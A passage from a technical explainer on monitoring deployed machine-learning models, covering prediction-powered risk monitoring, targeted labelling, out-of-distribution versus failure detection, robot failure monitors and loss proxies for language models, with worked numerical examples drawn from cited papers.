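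The same team compared this monitor with Detectron, the disagreement test, on health survey data. With batches of 2,000 inputs, Detectron detected 96% of the harmful shifts, but 61% of its alarms were false. The new monitor detected 40% of the shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. Detectron raised an alarm on 66% of batches of 100 inputs that contained no shift. Its calibration should keep that figure near 5%, so the comparison may reflect a mismatch between the calibration data and these batches more than a weakness in Detectron.

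### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

A monitor with even a few true labels can avoid relying on an assumption about the error predictor. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, uses a second model to generate labels for the unlabelled inputs. The monitor scores the deployed model against these synthetic labels, then corrects the result with a few true ones.

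For example, suppose a language model answers questions and a second model judges the answers. The judge marks 14% of the answers to 1,500 unlabelled questions as wrong. People have checked another 100 answers and found 21 wrong, but the judge marks only 15 of those 100 as wrong. The judge therefore underestimates the error rate on the checked answers by 6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 14% + (21% − 15%) = 20%.

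The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate. The two sets of questions come from the same distribution, so on average the judge marks the same share as wrong in both. The estimate adds one share and subtracts the other, so they cancel on average and leave the true error rate. This would not work if someone had picked the 100 questions because they looked difficult.

An inaccurate judge makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the true error rate is 20% and the judge also marks 20% of answers as wrong. The 100 checked answers alone give a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. If the judge is right 95% of the time, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, about the same as 260 checked answers would give without the judge. If the judge is right only 70% of the time, the standard error rises to 5.6 points, and the operator would do better without the judge.

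Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both of the judge's terms by a factor η. The estimate ignores the judge when η is 0 and uses it fully when η is 1. The best value in this example is about 0.8 for the good judge and 0.06 for the bad one. The monitor estimates η from the previous 60 time steps. Using the current step's data would let the same sampling errors affect both η and the estimate, which could bias the estimate.

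The corrected estimates then replace the observed losses in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, and the guarantee on false alarms still holds without any assumption about the shift or the judge. Another drawback is that a single corrected estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η, and this wider range increases the margin. The judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the noise enough to offset this increase.

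In the tests, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. For images with gradually increasing noise, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels at about step 800. A monitor without any labels raised no alarm in the period. When the synthetic labels were the deployed model's own predictions and the loss was squared error, the combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 790 for true labels alone.

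In the language-model test, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several standard collections. Harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the running risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with a judge and 530 without one. The table shows how the average alarm time depended on the judge.

| Judge | η fixed at 1 | η estimated from past data |
|---|---|---|
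| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Using the best judge cut the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170, which saved about 80 checked answers. Using the weakest judge with a fixed η saved almost none. These judges are much weaker than current models, so an operator could probably save more today.

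The third test came from telecommunications. A base station with 16 antennas decodes a phone's signal using statistics of the radio channel, which become outdated as the phone moves, so the station has to decide when to measure them again. True labels are easy to get here because the phone regularly sends pilot symbols that the station already knows. But each pilot takes up airtime that could carry data, so the test used only one per time step for monitoring, alongside 32 data symbols. The decoder's own output supplied the synthetic labels. The combined monitor again raised the alarm earlier on average than monitoring with pilots alone.

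The gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is a loose limit. A stricter one would lengthen the delays. The monitor tracks the running risk because they want to detect lasting degradation, so it can miss a recent failure that follows a long good record. It also needs some true labels at every step. They describe an extension for gaps between labels, but it relies on an assumption much like that of Amoukou and colleagues.

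### Choosing which cases to label

An operator who can label only 100 cases a week has to decide which ones to label. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the model's error rate. Targeting cases where the model is uncertain, or where equally good models disagree, finds more errors for an engineer to study, but the error rate among those cases overstates the model's overall error rate.

Suppose the model is uncertain about 200 of 1,000 cases, and is wrong on 40% of those and 2.5% of the other 800. Its overall error rate is 10%. If the clinic labels 80 of the uncertain cases and 20 of the others, it can expect about 32.5 errors in 100 labels. If someone then entered those labels into the monitor as a random sample, they would get an error rate of about 32.5% and raise a false alarm.

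Reweighting corrects this if the clinic chose cases at random within each group and recorded the selection probabilities. Each labelled uncertain case then stands for 2.5 cases, and each labelled confident case for 40. The estimate is (32 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 40) / 1,000 = 10%. But each error among the 20 confident cases adds 4 points to the estimate. The standard error is 3.0 points, the same as for 100 cases chosen entirely at random, so targeting uncertain cases has not made the estimate more precise. If the clinic instead labels 44 uncertain cases and 56 confident ones, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, which would take about 180 labels with entirely random selection.

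*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives the general rule that the probability of labelling a case should be proportional to the expected size of the prediction error there. The estimate uses predictions for all cases and adds a correction for each labelled case, divided by the probability of labelling it. If every case has the same probability, this reduces to the kind of correction that Zhang and colleagues use. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method could save more than 80% of the labels that an ordinary random sample without predictions would need.

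A model may be confident and wrong, so Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with uniform sampling to give every case some chance of selection. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, extend the approach to averages over pairs or larger groups of examples, the kind of calculation behind the AUC. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) finds the labelling probabilities by solving an optimization problem.

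Weighted labels are harder to use in a monitor that runs continuously. Zrnic and Candès's main confidence intervals are for a single analysis of a large sample, so repeated checks would need intervals that stay valid at all times. The bounds in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor also assume losses between 0 and 1. With a weight of 40, a single loss can reach 40, which makes the margin much wider. Keeping two samples is simpler. The clinic could label 70 random cases a week for the alarm and 30 targeted cases for diagnosis, and leave the targeted cases out of the error estimate.

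Labels that arrive without anyone choosing them are often targeted too. If the clinic biopsies only the women whom the model flags, it soon learns which flags were needless but hears of missed cancers much later. Reweighting can't correct this, because the unflagged women had no chance of being labelled. The clinic would have to arrange follow-up for a random sample of them.

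## Judging a single input: unfamiliar or likely to be wrong

A radiologist needs more than a model's average error rate to decide whether to trust its output on the next mammogram. The software has to score each input as it arrives and, if the score is too high, withhold the output or pass the case to a person. OOD detection flags unfamiliar inputs, which may come from a different distribution, while failure detection flags inputs the model may be wrong about.

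Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give examples for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the small photographs in ten classes:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled "ship" |
| Unfamiliar input | A cat brightened by a factor of four, still labelled "cat" | A dinosaur, for which none of the ten labels is right |

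An OOD detector should flag the bright cat and the dinosaur, and a failure detector should flag the frog and the dinosaur. Only the failure detector's right answer depends on the model, since another network might recognize the frog, but the OOD detector's right answer is less clear-cut. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. These figures don't show how bright a photograph must be to count as OOD.

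### Likelihood scores

The most direct way to look for unfamiliar inputs is to estimate the density of the reference data and flag any input where that density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a network that calculates an exact density for any image. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, then compared the likelihood it gave to new CIFAR-10 photographs with the likelihood it gave to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image.

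The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per colour value and the house numbers 2.389. An image has 3,072 colour values, so Glow gave a typical house number about 2^3300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, as did Glow when the researchers trained it on pictures of clothes and tested it on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

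Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result partly to the variance of the data. Inputs that vary less than the reference data can lie where the density is highest, as they do under shift B. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that likelihoods mostly reflect low-level features shared by many image datasets, so what an image shows has little effect on them.

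### Density depends on the encoding

A perfect density model would not solve the problem, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, because density depends on how the data are encoded. If g is a reversible change of encoding for a single variable, the density of the encoded value is

p(x) / |g′(x)|

The density falls where g spreads values apart and rises where g squeezes them together. Suppose a sensor records brightness x between 0 and 1, and brighter readings are more common, with density 2x. Another sensor might store x² or x⁴ instead. All three files contain the same information, since anyone could recover x from them, but the densities differ:

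| | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark reading, x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| Bright reading, x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

The dark reading is more unusual in the first file, and the bright reading is more unusual in the last. Every reading in the middle file has the same density, because x² is the cumulative distribution function of x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, for any ranking of the inputs, some reversible encoding produces it.

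A common fix is to flag inputs with unusually high or low density. This would catch the house numbers, but it also depends on the encoding, and it would flag nothing in the middle file.

Dividing by a second density in the same encoding solves the problem, because g′(x) cancels. The KL divergence and an ideal domain classifier rely on such ratios, and the batch of deployment inputs supplies the second density. A single input doesn't supply a second density, so someone has to guess how foreign inputs are distributed.

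Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use a simple case to show that a worse density model can be a better detector. Reference inputs have a mean of 0, foreign inputs have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The exact reference density is the same at −2 and 2, so both values look equally unusual. But if reference and foreign inputs are equally common, an input of −2 is about 400 times as likely to be a reference input as a foreign one. The exact density therefore has an AUC of only 0.86, while a model wrongly centred far to the left ranks higher values as more unusual and has an AUC of 0.92.

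### What diffusion models have added

Newer detectors use diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. Their likelihoods are little better than Glow's at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so most of these detectors use another property of the model. One approach is to add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model trained on reference images should restore unfamiliar ones badly.

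That expectation can fail when an unfamiliar input is easy to restore. Suppose reference inputs are −1 or 1, equally often, and a foreign input is 0. After noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, the best guess at the original value always lies between −1 and 1. The mean squared error is 0.45 for reference inputs and 0.39 for the foreign one, so the foreign input looks more familiar. The model's uncertainty about the original value ranks them correctly, since its average variance is 0.61 for the foreign input and 0.45 for reference inputs.

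*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this uncertainty as its score. It estimates the spread of the clean images compatible with a noisy one, along the few directions where those images vary most. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) combines the restoration error with a measure of how strongly the diffusion model's internal features respond to small changes in the noisy image. The *DUO* paper compares detectors on 12 pairs drawn from four image datasets, with one dataset in each pair as the reference. The table gives the AUCs.

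| | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Restoration error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| EigenScore | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| DUO | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

DUO separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, so the failure of 2018 is no longer a good reason to dismiss generative detectors altogether. It is also fast enough for many uses, at 0.28 seconds per image compared with 9.5 for EigenScore. But it barely beats guessing when the reference set is CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and the unfamiliar images are celebrity faces. Another diffusion method, DiffPath, reached 0.89 on that pair but only 0.33 with house numbers as the reference set and faces as the unfamiliar images. An operator who doesn't know what kind of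 unfamiliar images will arrive therefore can't tell in advance which detector will fail.

Li and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Its training loss identified unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals fairly well, but failed badly on close-ups of textures, many of which the model restored accurately without having trained on them.

They also see a more basic limit. Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. An accurate model gives each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed, so every dog looks more suspicious than every cat. Someone who wants to catch pictures of cars should ignore breed, but someone looking for a new breed should not, so the reference data alone can't determine which differences should count.

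### Confidence and feature distance

Confidence scores and feature distances come from the deployed classifier, so they don't need a separate generative model. A confidence score is usually the highest class probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using this probability to detect errors and out-of-distribution inputs, since both tend to get lower values than correctly classified examples.

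A feature distance uses the list of numbers, z, that the network computes just before it assigns a class. The software records the average μ of these features for each class in the training data, and their covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis score of a new input is its smallest distance to any class:

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The score measures each deviation relative to the normal spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and an input differs from the class average by 0.5 on each. The first feature adds 0.25 to the score and the second adds 25.

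Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures whether an input comes from another distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs only has to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. If an airplane shares some features typical of dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a dog.

The airplane example is hypothetical, but they tested a similar case. They trained a network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for cats and dogs overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537.

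To find out whether a better distance would help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from foreign images by their features, using labels that no real detector would have. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the hardest foreign set, which contains new classes of object, from ImageNet. With the largest network they tried, its AUC was still more than 0.05 short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

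The Mahalanobis score did worse than the oracle, partly because it also uses features that don't help identify the foreign images. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised its AUC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the foreign images, and the directions that worked best for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

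Confidence scores failed in other ways. ImageNet photographs that contain several kinds of object got uncertain labels, although they are ordinary for that dataset. Uncertainty distinguished them from images of new classes with an AUC of only about 0.6. Photographs of striped textures got labels as confident as ordinary images did. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones, on average across 14 networks and three foreign datasets.

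The usual remedies had costs or limits of their own:

- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a network to be uncertain about a set of foreign images usually improved detection of new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** This worked only when the foreign images in training resembled those that came later.
- **Measuring disagreement among plausible models.** With more reference data, fewer models remain plausible and their disagreement shrinks, but the foreign inputs are as foreign as before.

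These results are a strong case against using a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs in general, but a weaker case against using it to detect failures. If a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, the model may well choose the wrong object as its label, so a person should probably check it. The dogs that the network can't distinguish from cats are a problem for both uses.

### Detecting errors instead

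Guérin and colleagues argue that the purpose of monitoring individual inputs is to stop wrong outputs, so researchers should test a monitor by counting how many it stops. Most published tests, including those of TASTE, instead count how many foreign or altered inputs a method flags.

To show the difference, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every foreign or altered image and no others. They ran it with two networks on each of 27 test sets, which contained new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks. Even on new classes, where every output must be wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most tests, because the model also makes mistakes on familiar images. On altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

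The share of errors that an OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose a model is wrong on 7.5% of familiar images and on every foreign one. If half of all images are foreign, as in many benchmarks, a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors. If only 1% are foreign, it catches 12%.

The best method also depended on the test. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently at detecting foreign inputs than at detecting errors. One easy way to improve error detection was to define what counts as normal using only the training images that the network gets right. For a simple monitor based on the range of the features, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without lowering the share of alarms that were correct.

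Experiments on medical images show the trade-off between the scores. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasounds without written annotations, then tested them on images with rulers or annotations. The table gives the AUCs for one of their two networks.

| | Skin, finding rulers | Skin, finding errors | Breast, finding annotations | Breast, finding errors |
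|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The Mahalanobis score was clearly better at finding the marks, and confidence was better at finding errors, though only slightly on the skin images. Neither was good at finding errors. An AUC of 0.66 means that a wrong diagnosis gets a more suspicious score than a right one only about two times in three.

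A failure detector can also accept a diagnosis that is right for the wrong reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the marks out of all 478 marked images and checked whether the diagnosis changed. Diagnoses that were right only while the ruler or annotation was there made up a larger share of the marked images that passed the confidence filter than of all marked images. Those diagnoses could become wrong if another clinic used rulers differently. Filtering by both scores left diagnoses that were more accurate and less dependent on the marks, but it rejected more images.

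*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the reasons for an output more directly. Its monitor rejects an input if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which the output normally depends. The monitor could therefore reject an image that looked normal and produced a confident output. It would still accept a wrong output based on the right features.

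### When the text changes

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compares density and confidence on 14 pairs of text datasets. The density score was the perplexity of a language model trained on the reference texts, which is high when the words are hard for the model to predict. The confidence score came from a separate classifier.

They classified 12 of the pairs as background shifts, in which mainly the style or subject changed, as when a model trained on film reviews is applied to reviews of businesses. The other two were semantic shifts, in which the new texts belonged to classes absent from the classifier's training data. Density had the higher AUC on 11 of the 12 background shifts, while confidence had the higher AUC on both semantic shifts.

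The table shows six of the pairs. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Reference texts | New texts | Density | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.99 | 0.58 | 93.8% to 94.4% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 98.2% to 88.9% |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.95 | 0.79 | 90.1% to 67.5% |
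| MNLI | RTE | 0.68 | 0.77 | 84.8% to 76.5% |
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | 0.60 | 0.79 | No right class |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | 0.75 | 0.89 | No right class |

Density is clearly the better OOD detector on the background shifts. But it detected the move from film reviews to business reviews almost perfectly, even though the classifier did slightly better on the business reviews. An operator who withheld every flagged output would have lost nearly all the classifier's outputs on business reviews for no benefit.

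Confidence tracked the drop in accuracy much more closely. Of the 12 background shifts, it had an AUC above 0.75 on the five where accuracy fell most, by 6 to 23 points. It was at or below 0.67 on the other seven, where accuracy fell by no more than 5 points or rose. The shifts reuse the same six datasets, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent cases would be.

Density also failed on text, much as it did with house numbers. Language models assign high likelihood to repetitive text because repetition is easy to predict. When the new examples had "and true is true" added five times, density had an AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing. Confidence did about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.52.

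### Which score for which decision

Confidence is the best of these scores to start with when deciding whether a person should check an output. The operator can set its threshold by counting how many errors it catches in labelled reference examples for a given number of checks. Suppose a service receives 10,000 photographs a day, 10 of them foreign, and the model is wrong on 5% of the familiar ones. At the average rates Li and colleagues found, confidence would flag about 500 familiar photographs and only 3 foreign ones. That makes it a very poor OOD detector, but if the model is wrong on 30% of the flagged familiar photographs, people who check them will find about 150 errors, compared with 25 in a random 500.

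For images, a feature distance or a diffusion-based score is usually better than confidence for deciding whether an input belongs in the system. A mammography system should reject a knee X-ray, however high the model's confidence. If the operator can list the likely mistakes, such as the wrong body part or a covered lens, training a classifier on examples of them is safer. For text, perplexity suits a change of style or source, and confidence did better on new topics, at least in the two cases tested.

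As with batches, detecting a change in something the model ignores requires a score based on the raw inputs, because the change would affect neither confidence nor feature distance.

When both decisions matter, as in a hospital, the operator can use two scores with separate thresholds and record which one raised each alarm. A doctor can settle an uncertain diagnosis by reading the image again, but a run of unfamiliar images may mean someone has to check the scanner.

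## Checking robots and language models

Unlike a classifier that reads mammograms, robots and language models affect their own later inputs. A robot's movement changes what its camera sees next, and a language model's earlier words become part of its input, so small errors can add up. If a robot arm has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If the chance is 2%, it completes the task 13% of the time.

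The steps within a run also depend on each other, so an operator learns much less about the failure rate from 100 steps of one run than from 100 separate runs. Often, no single output is the right one to compare with. An arm can lift a mug by its handle or its rim, and two good summaries of a report may share few sentences. The operator therefore has to judge the result of a whole run or answer, score how bad it is, and use that score in place of the loss.

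### Testing the cost of a robot's runs

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, count a shift as relevant only if it raises the robot's expected cost. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the robot's policy, the network that chooses its actions, on a sample of environments. Then compute an upper limit B on its expected cost in such environments.
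2. Run the robot in n new environments and record its average cost C, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. If C is above B, calculate exp(−2n(C − B)²). This is an upper limit on the p-value for the hypothesis that the expected cost has not risen. Raise an alarm if it is 0.05 or less.

A policy usually does better in the environments it trained on than in new ones, so its average training cost would be too low a limit. B adds an allowance to that average. The allowance comes from PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory, and it grows with how much training changed the policy and shrinks with the number of training environments. The comparison works much like Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor with a tolerance of zero. A matching test in the other direction can show that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. If neither test is conclusive, the method returns "unknown".

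In the first experiment, a simulated arm learned to grasp 500 mugs. The cost was 0 for a successful lift and 1 for a failure. B was 0.1, with a 1% chance of being too low. With ten runs, the alarm requires at least five failures, since exp(−20 × 0.4²) is 0.04. The test would typically need about 150 runs to detect a rise in the failure rate to only 20%.

The test detected larger changes after far fewer grasps. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, it raised an alarm after four grasps in simulation and three on a real robot arm. However, they calculated the result after every grasp, and the test does not correct for repeated checks.

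The second experiment used a drone that chooses a manoeuvre from a depth image. The cost rises towards 1 as the drone gets closer to an obstacle. In one simulated course, the obstacles were arranged differently than in training, but the expected cost was within 0.02 of its training value. Two standard detectors based on the policy's output scores raised an alarm on 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the cost test raised one on 0.1%. Part of this gap comes from poor calibration, because the two detectors also raised too many alarms in environments like the training ones.

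In tests with a real drone, a fan created wind of up to about 5 metres per second, and the strongest wind set off the alarm. The depth image doesn't show wind, so a test on that image or on the policy's output could not have detected it. A course with narrower gaps did not set off the alarm. The p-value limit for that course was 0.19, so the average cost was about 0.29 above B, but ten flights were too few to confirm a rise of that size.

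The main drawback is that the robot has to run, and perhaps fail, before the detector has any data. That is acceptable when failure means a dropped bowl, but much less so when a drone might hit someone. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future work, so that the robot wouldn't have to fail first.

### Prediction errors that affect a car's plan

Some costs rise before an accident happens, such as the cost a self-driving car's planner assigns to being close to another vehicle. The car forecasts how other road users will move and plans accordingly. When another car turns after being forecast to go straight, the error matters much more if that car turns into the self-driving car's lane than if it turns away.

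*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) uses the planner's cost to tell these cases apart. The detector samples possible futures from the forecast and calculates the cost of each. As the real future unfolds, it raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as nearly all of the predicted ones. In one version, the detector draws 59 samples and raises an alarm only if the actual cost is at least as high as all of them. An actual cost outside the top 5% of the predicted distribution then has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

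They tested this on 2,568 short stretches of driving. Labelling by eye, they judged that a wrong forecast was harmful in 3.5% of them. The table shows three of the six detectors, each at its best threshold.

| | AUC | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost against predicted costs | 0.95 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Probability of the observed movement | 0.69 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

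The last detector flags movements that were improbable under the forecast, whether or not they affected the car. Because harmful cases are rare, only about 6% of its alarms would be for harmful errors, compared with 28% for the cost-based detector. Two older tests applied to the planner's costs had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.91, so most of the cost-based detector's advantage comes from using those costs rather than from how it tests them.

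On logs of human driving without collisions, the probability detector flagged 58.5% of cases, while the cost-based detectors flagged 5% to 6%. The 58.5% figure depends on an arbitrary threshold, so the AUCs are a fairer comparison.

Defining harm remained a problem. When the researchers set the detector to miss at most 5% of cases in the top 5% of predicted costs, it missed 13.9% of the cases they had labelled harmful. They had evidently also labelled some errors with less extreme costs as harmful.

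### Unfamiliar scenes and stalled robots

A robot's errors affect its later inputs, which gives density-based detection an advantage it lacks with a classifier. When an arm drops an object, for example, the images that follow differ from those in successful runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested nine scores that need only successful runs for training. A density score for image features and robot states was the most consistent, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons and 9 of 12 on real robots.

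The same score can't easily separate a failure from a new situation that the robot can handle. In tests on real robots, one task started with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, and another used a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Most methods did worse with thresholds from the original conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Setting thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions avoids much of the problem, but the robot must first succeed in those conditions.

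Another remedy is to require a second sign of trouble. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raise an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy is uncertain about its next movements. They measure uncertainty by entropy, because a policy that can go left or right around an obstacle may produce very different movements without being unsure of either. Across five tasks, the combined alarm caught 91% of failures and passed 65% of successful runs. When either sign alone could trigger it, the alarm caught every failure but passed only 5% of successful runs.

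A robot can also fail in familiar surroundings while moving confidently. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that a policy's movements may look plausible while it stalls or undoes earlier work. One way to detect this is to use a separate model that understands video. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses such a model and also checks whether successive planned movements are consistent.

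Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, read progress from the policy itself. They used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. From successful runs, they trained a linear formula, or probe, to estimate from the model's internal activations what share of the run remains. The monitor then calculates

score = (estimated share remaining) − (1 − time elapsed / average length of a successful run)

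Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 15 seconds, 25% of the run should remain. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the score is 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold.

The table gives AUCs for telling failed simulated runs from successful ones. In the last column, the monitors had no training data from the tasks they were tested on, although the robot's policy did.

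| | Trained on failures | All six tasks | Tasks new to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Failure classifier (SAFE-MLP) | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Density of the policy's features | No | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Density of separate image features | No | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The density scores did almost as well as the probe on familiar tasks, but much worse on new ones. This is good evidence for using a task-relevant signal when a robot's work changes often. The probe also takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 550 milliseconds for a large video-based model.

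Results on a real arm were less clear, with only 20 runs for each of six tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe identified the moments after a failure with an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the density of the policy's features. But the plain averages of the six task scores favor density, at 0.76 to the probe's 0.72. The probe did worst on pouring coffee beans, with an AUC of 0.26. The researchers suggest that spilled beans are too small in the image to register, yet the probe reached 0.84 on this task when its training data excluded the task. On tasks new to the monitor, the probe led density by 0.81 to 0.69.

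The probe's warnings also tend to come late. In simulation, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had detected 19% of failures halfway through the run and 64% by the end. Some of those late detections may have little to do with the probe, since the formula gives a high score to any run that lasts far longer than average. However, learned estimates of progress can reflect more than elapsed time. In examples from *PF-RL* (2026), which uses a different progress measure, the estimate levelled off or fell when an object slipped and rose again once the robot recovered.

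A more serious limitation is that a robot can make steady progress on the wrong task. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier simulation study, changed the fruit named in an instruction, for example from a pear to a peach. In all ten episodes the robot still reached for the original fruit. In a separate test of swapped instructions, the probe's estimate hardly changed. Training a probe on swapped instructions made it respond to them, but it then explained only 33% of the variation in progress on ordinary runs, down from 95%.

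### Improbable prompts and wrong answers

The swapped fruit shows how a familiar-looking instruction can lead to the wrong behaviour. The same can happen with a language model, because the right answer may depend on one word of the prompt, while the prompt's probability depends on all of them.

Suppose a prompt has 200 words and a language model assigns them an average log-probability of −3, which gives a perplexity of about 20. Adding "not", with a log-probability of −5, raises the perplexity only to 20.3, but it may reverse the right answer. If a customer instead misspells 50 of the words, and each misspelling lowers the log-probability by 2, the perplexity rises to 33, but a capable model will probably still understand the question.

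Under concept shift, the right answer to a prompt can change while the prompt stays the same, as when customers ask about a refund policy that the company has just revised. Perplexity is still useful for noticing a new source or style of text, as in the comparisons of text datasets, but the operator also needs some measure of the answers.

### What can stand in for the loss

**Task success** is the most direct measure when the operator can check the result, for example by running tests on code the model wrote. It becomes unreliable if the tests don't cover new kinds of request. Similarly, a support service that counts a case as solved when the customer stops writing will overestimate its success, because some customers will have given up.

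**Human review** can cover answers that no automatic test can score, but it is slow, and reviewers may disagree. Reviewers may also miss errors when the subject changes. For example, bank staff who reliably check answers about mortgages may be poor judges of answers about foreign tax.

**The rate of a specific behaviour**, such as refusing a request, is easy to track but depends on what people ask. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. If harmful requests rise from 1% to 5% of the total, the refusal rate rises from 2.8% to 5.9%, even though the model treats each kind as before. The operator therefore has to track the rate separately for each kind. If software identifies the refusals, someone also has to check that it detects refusals worded in new ways.

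**A judge model** can score large numbers of answers, but its errors distort the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe these errors with two numbers: q₁, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge will on average accept a share

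p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

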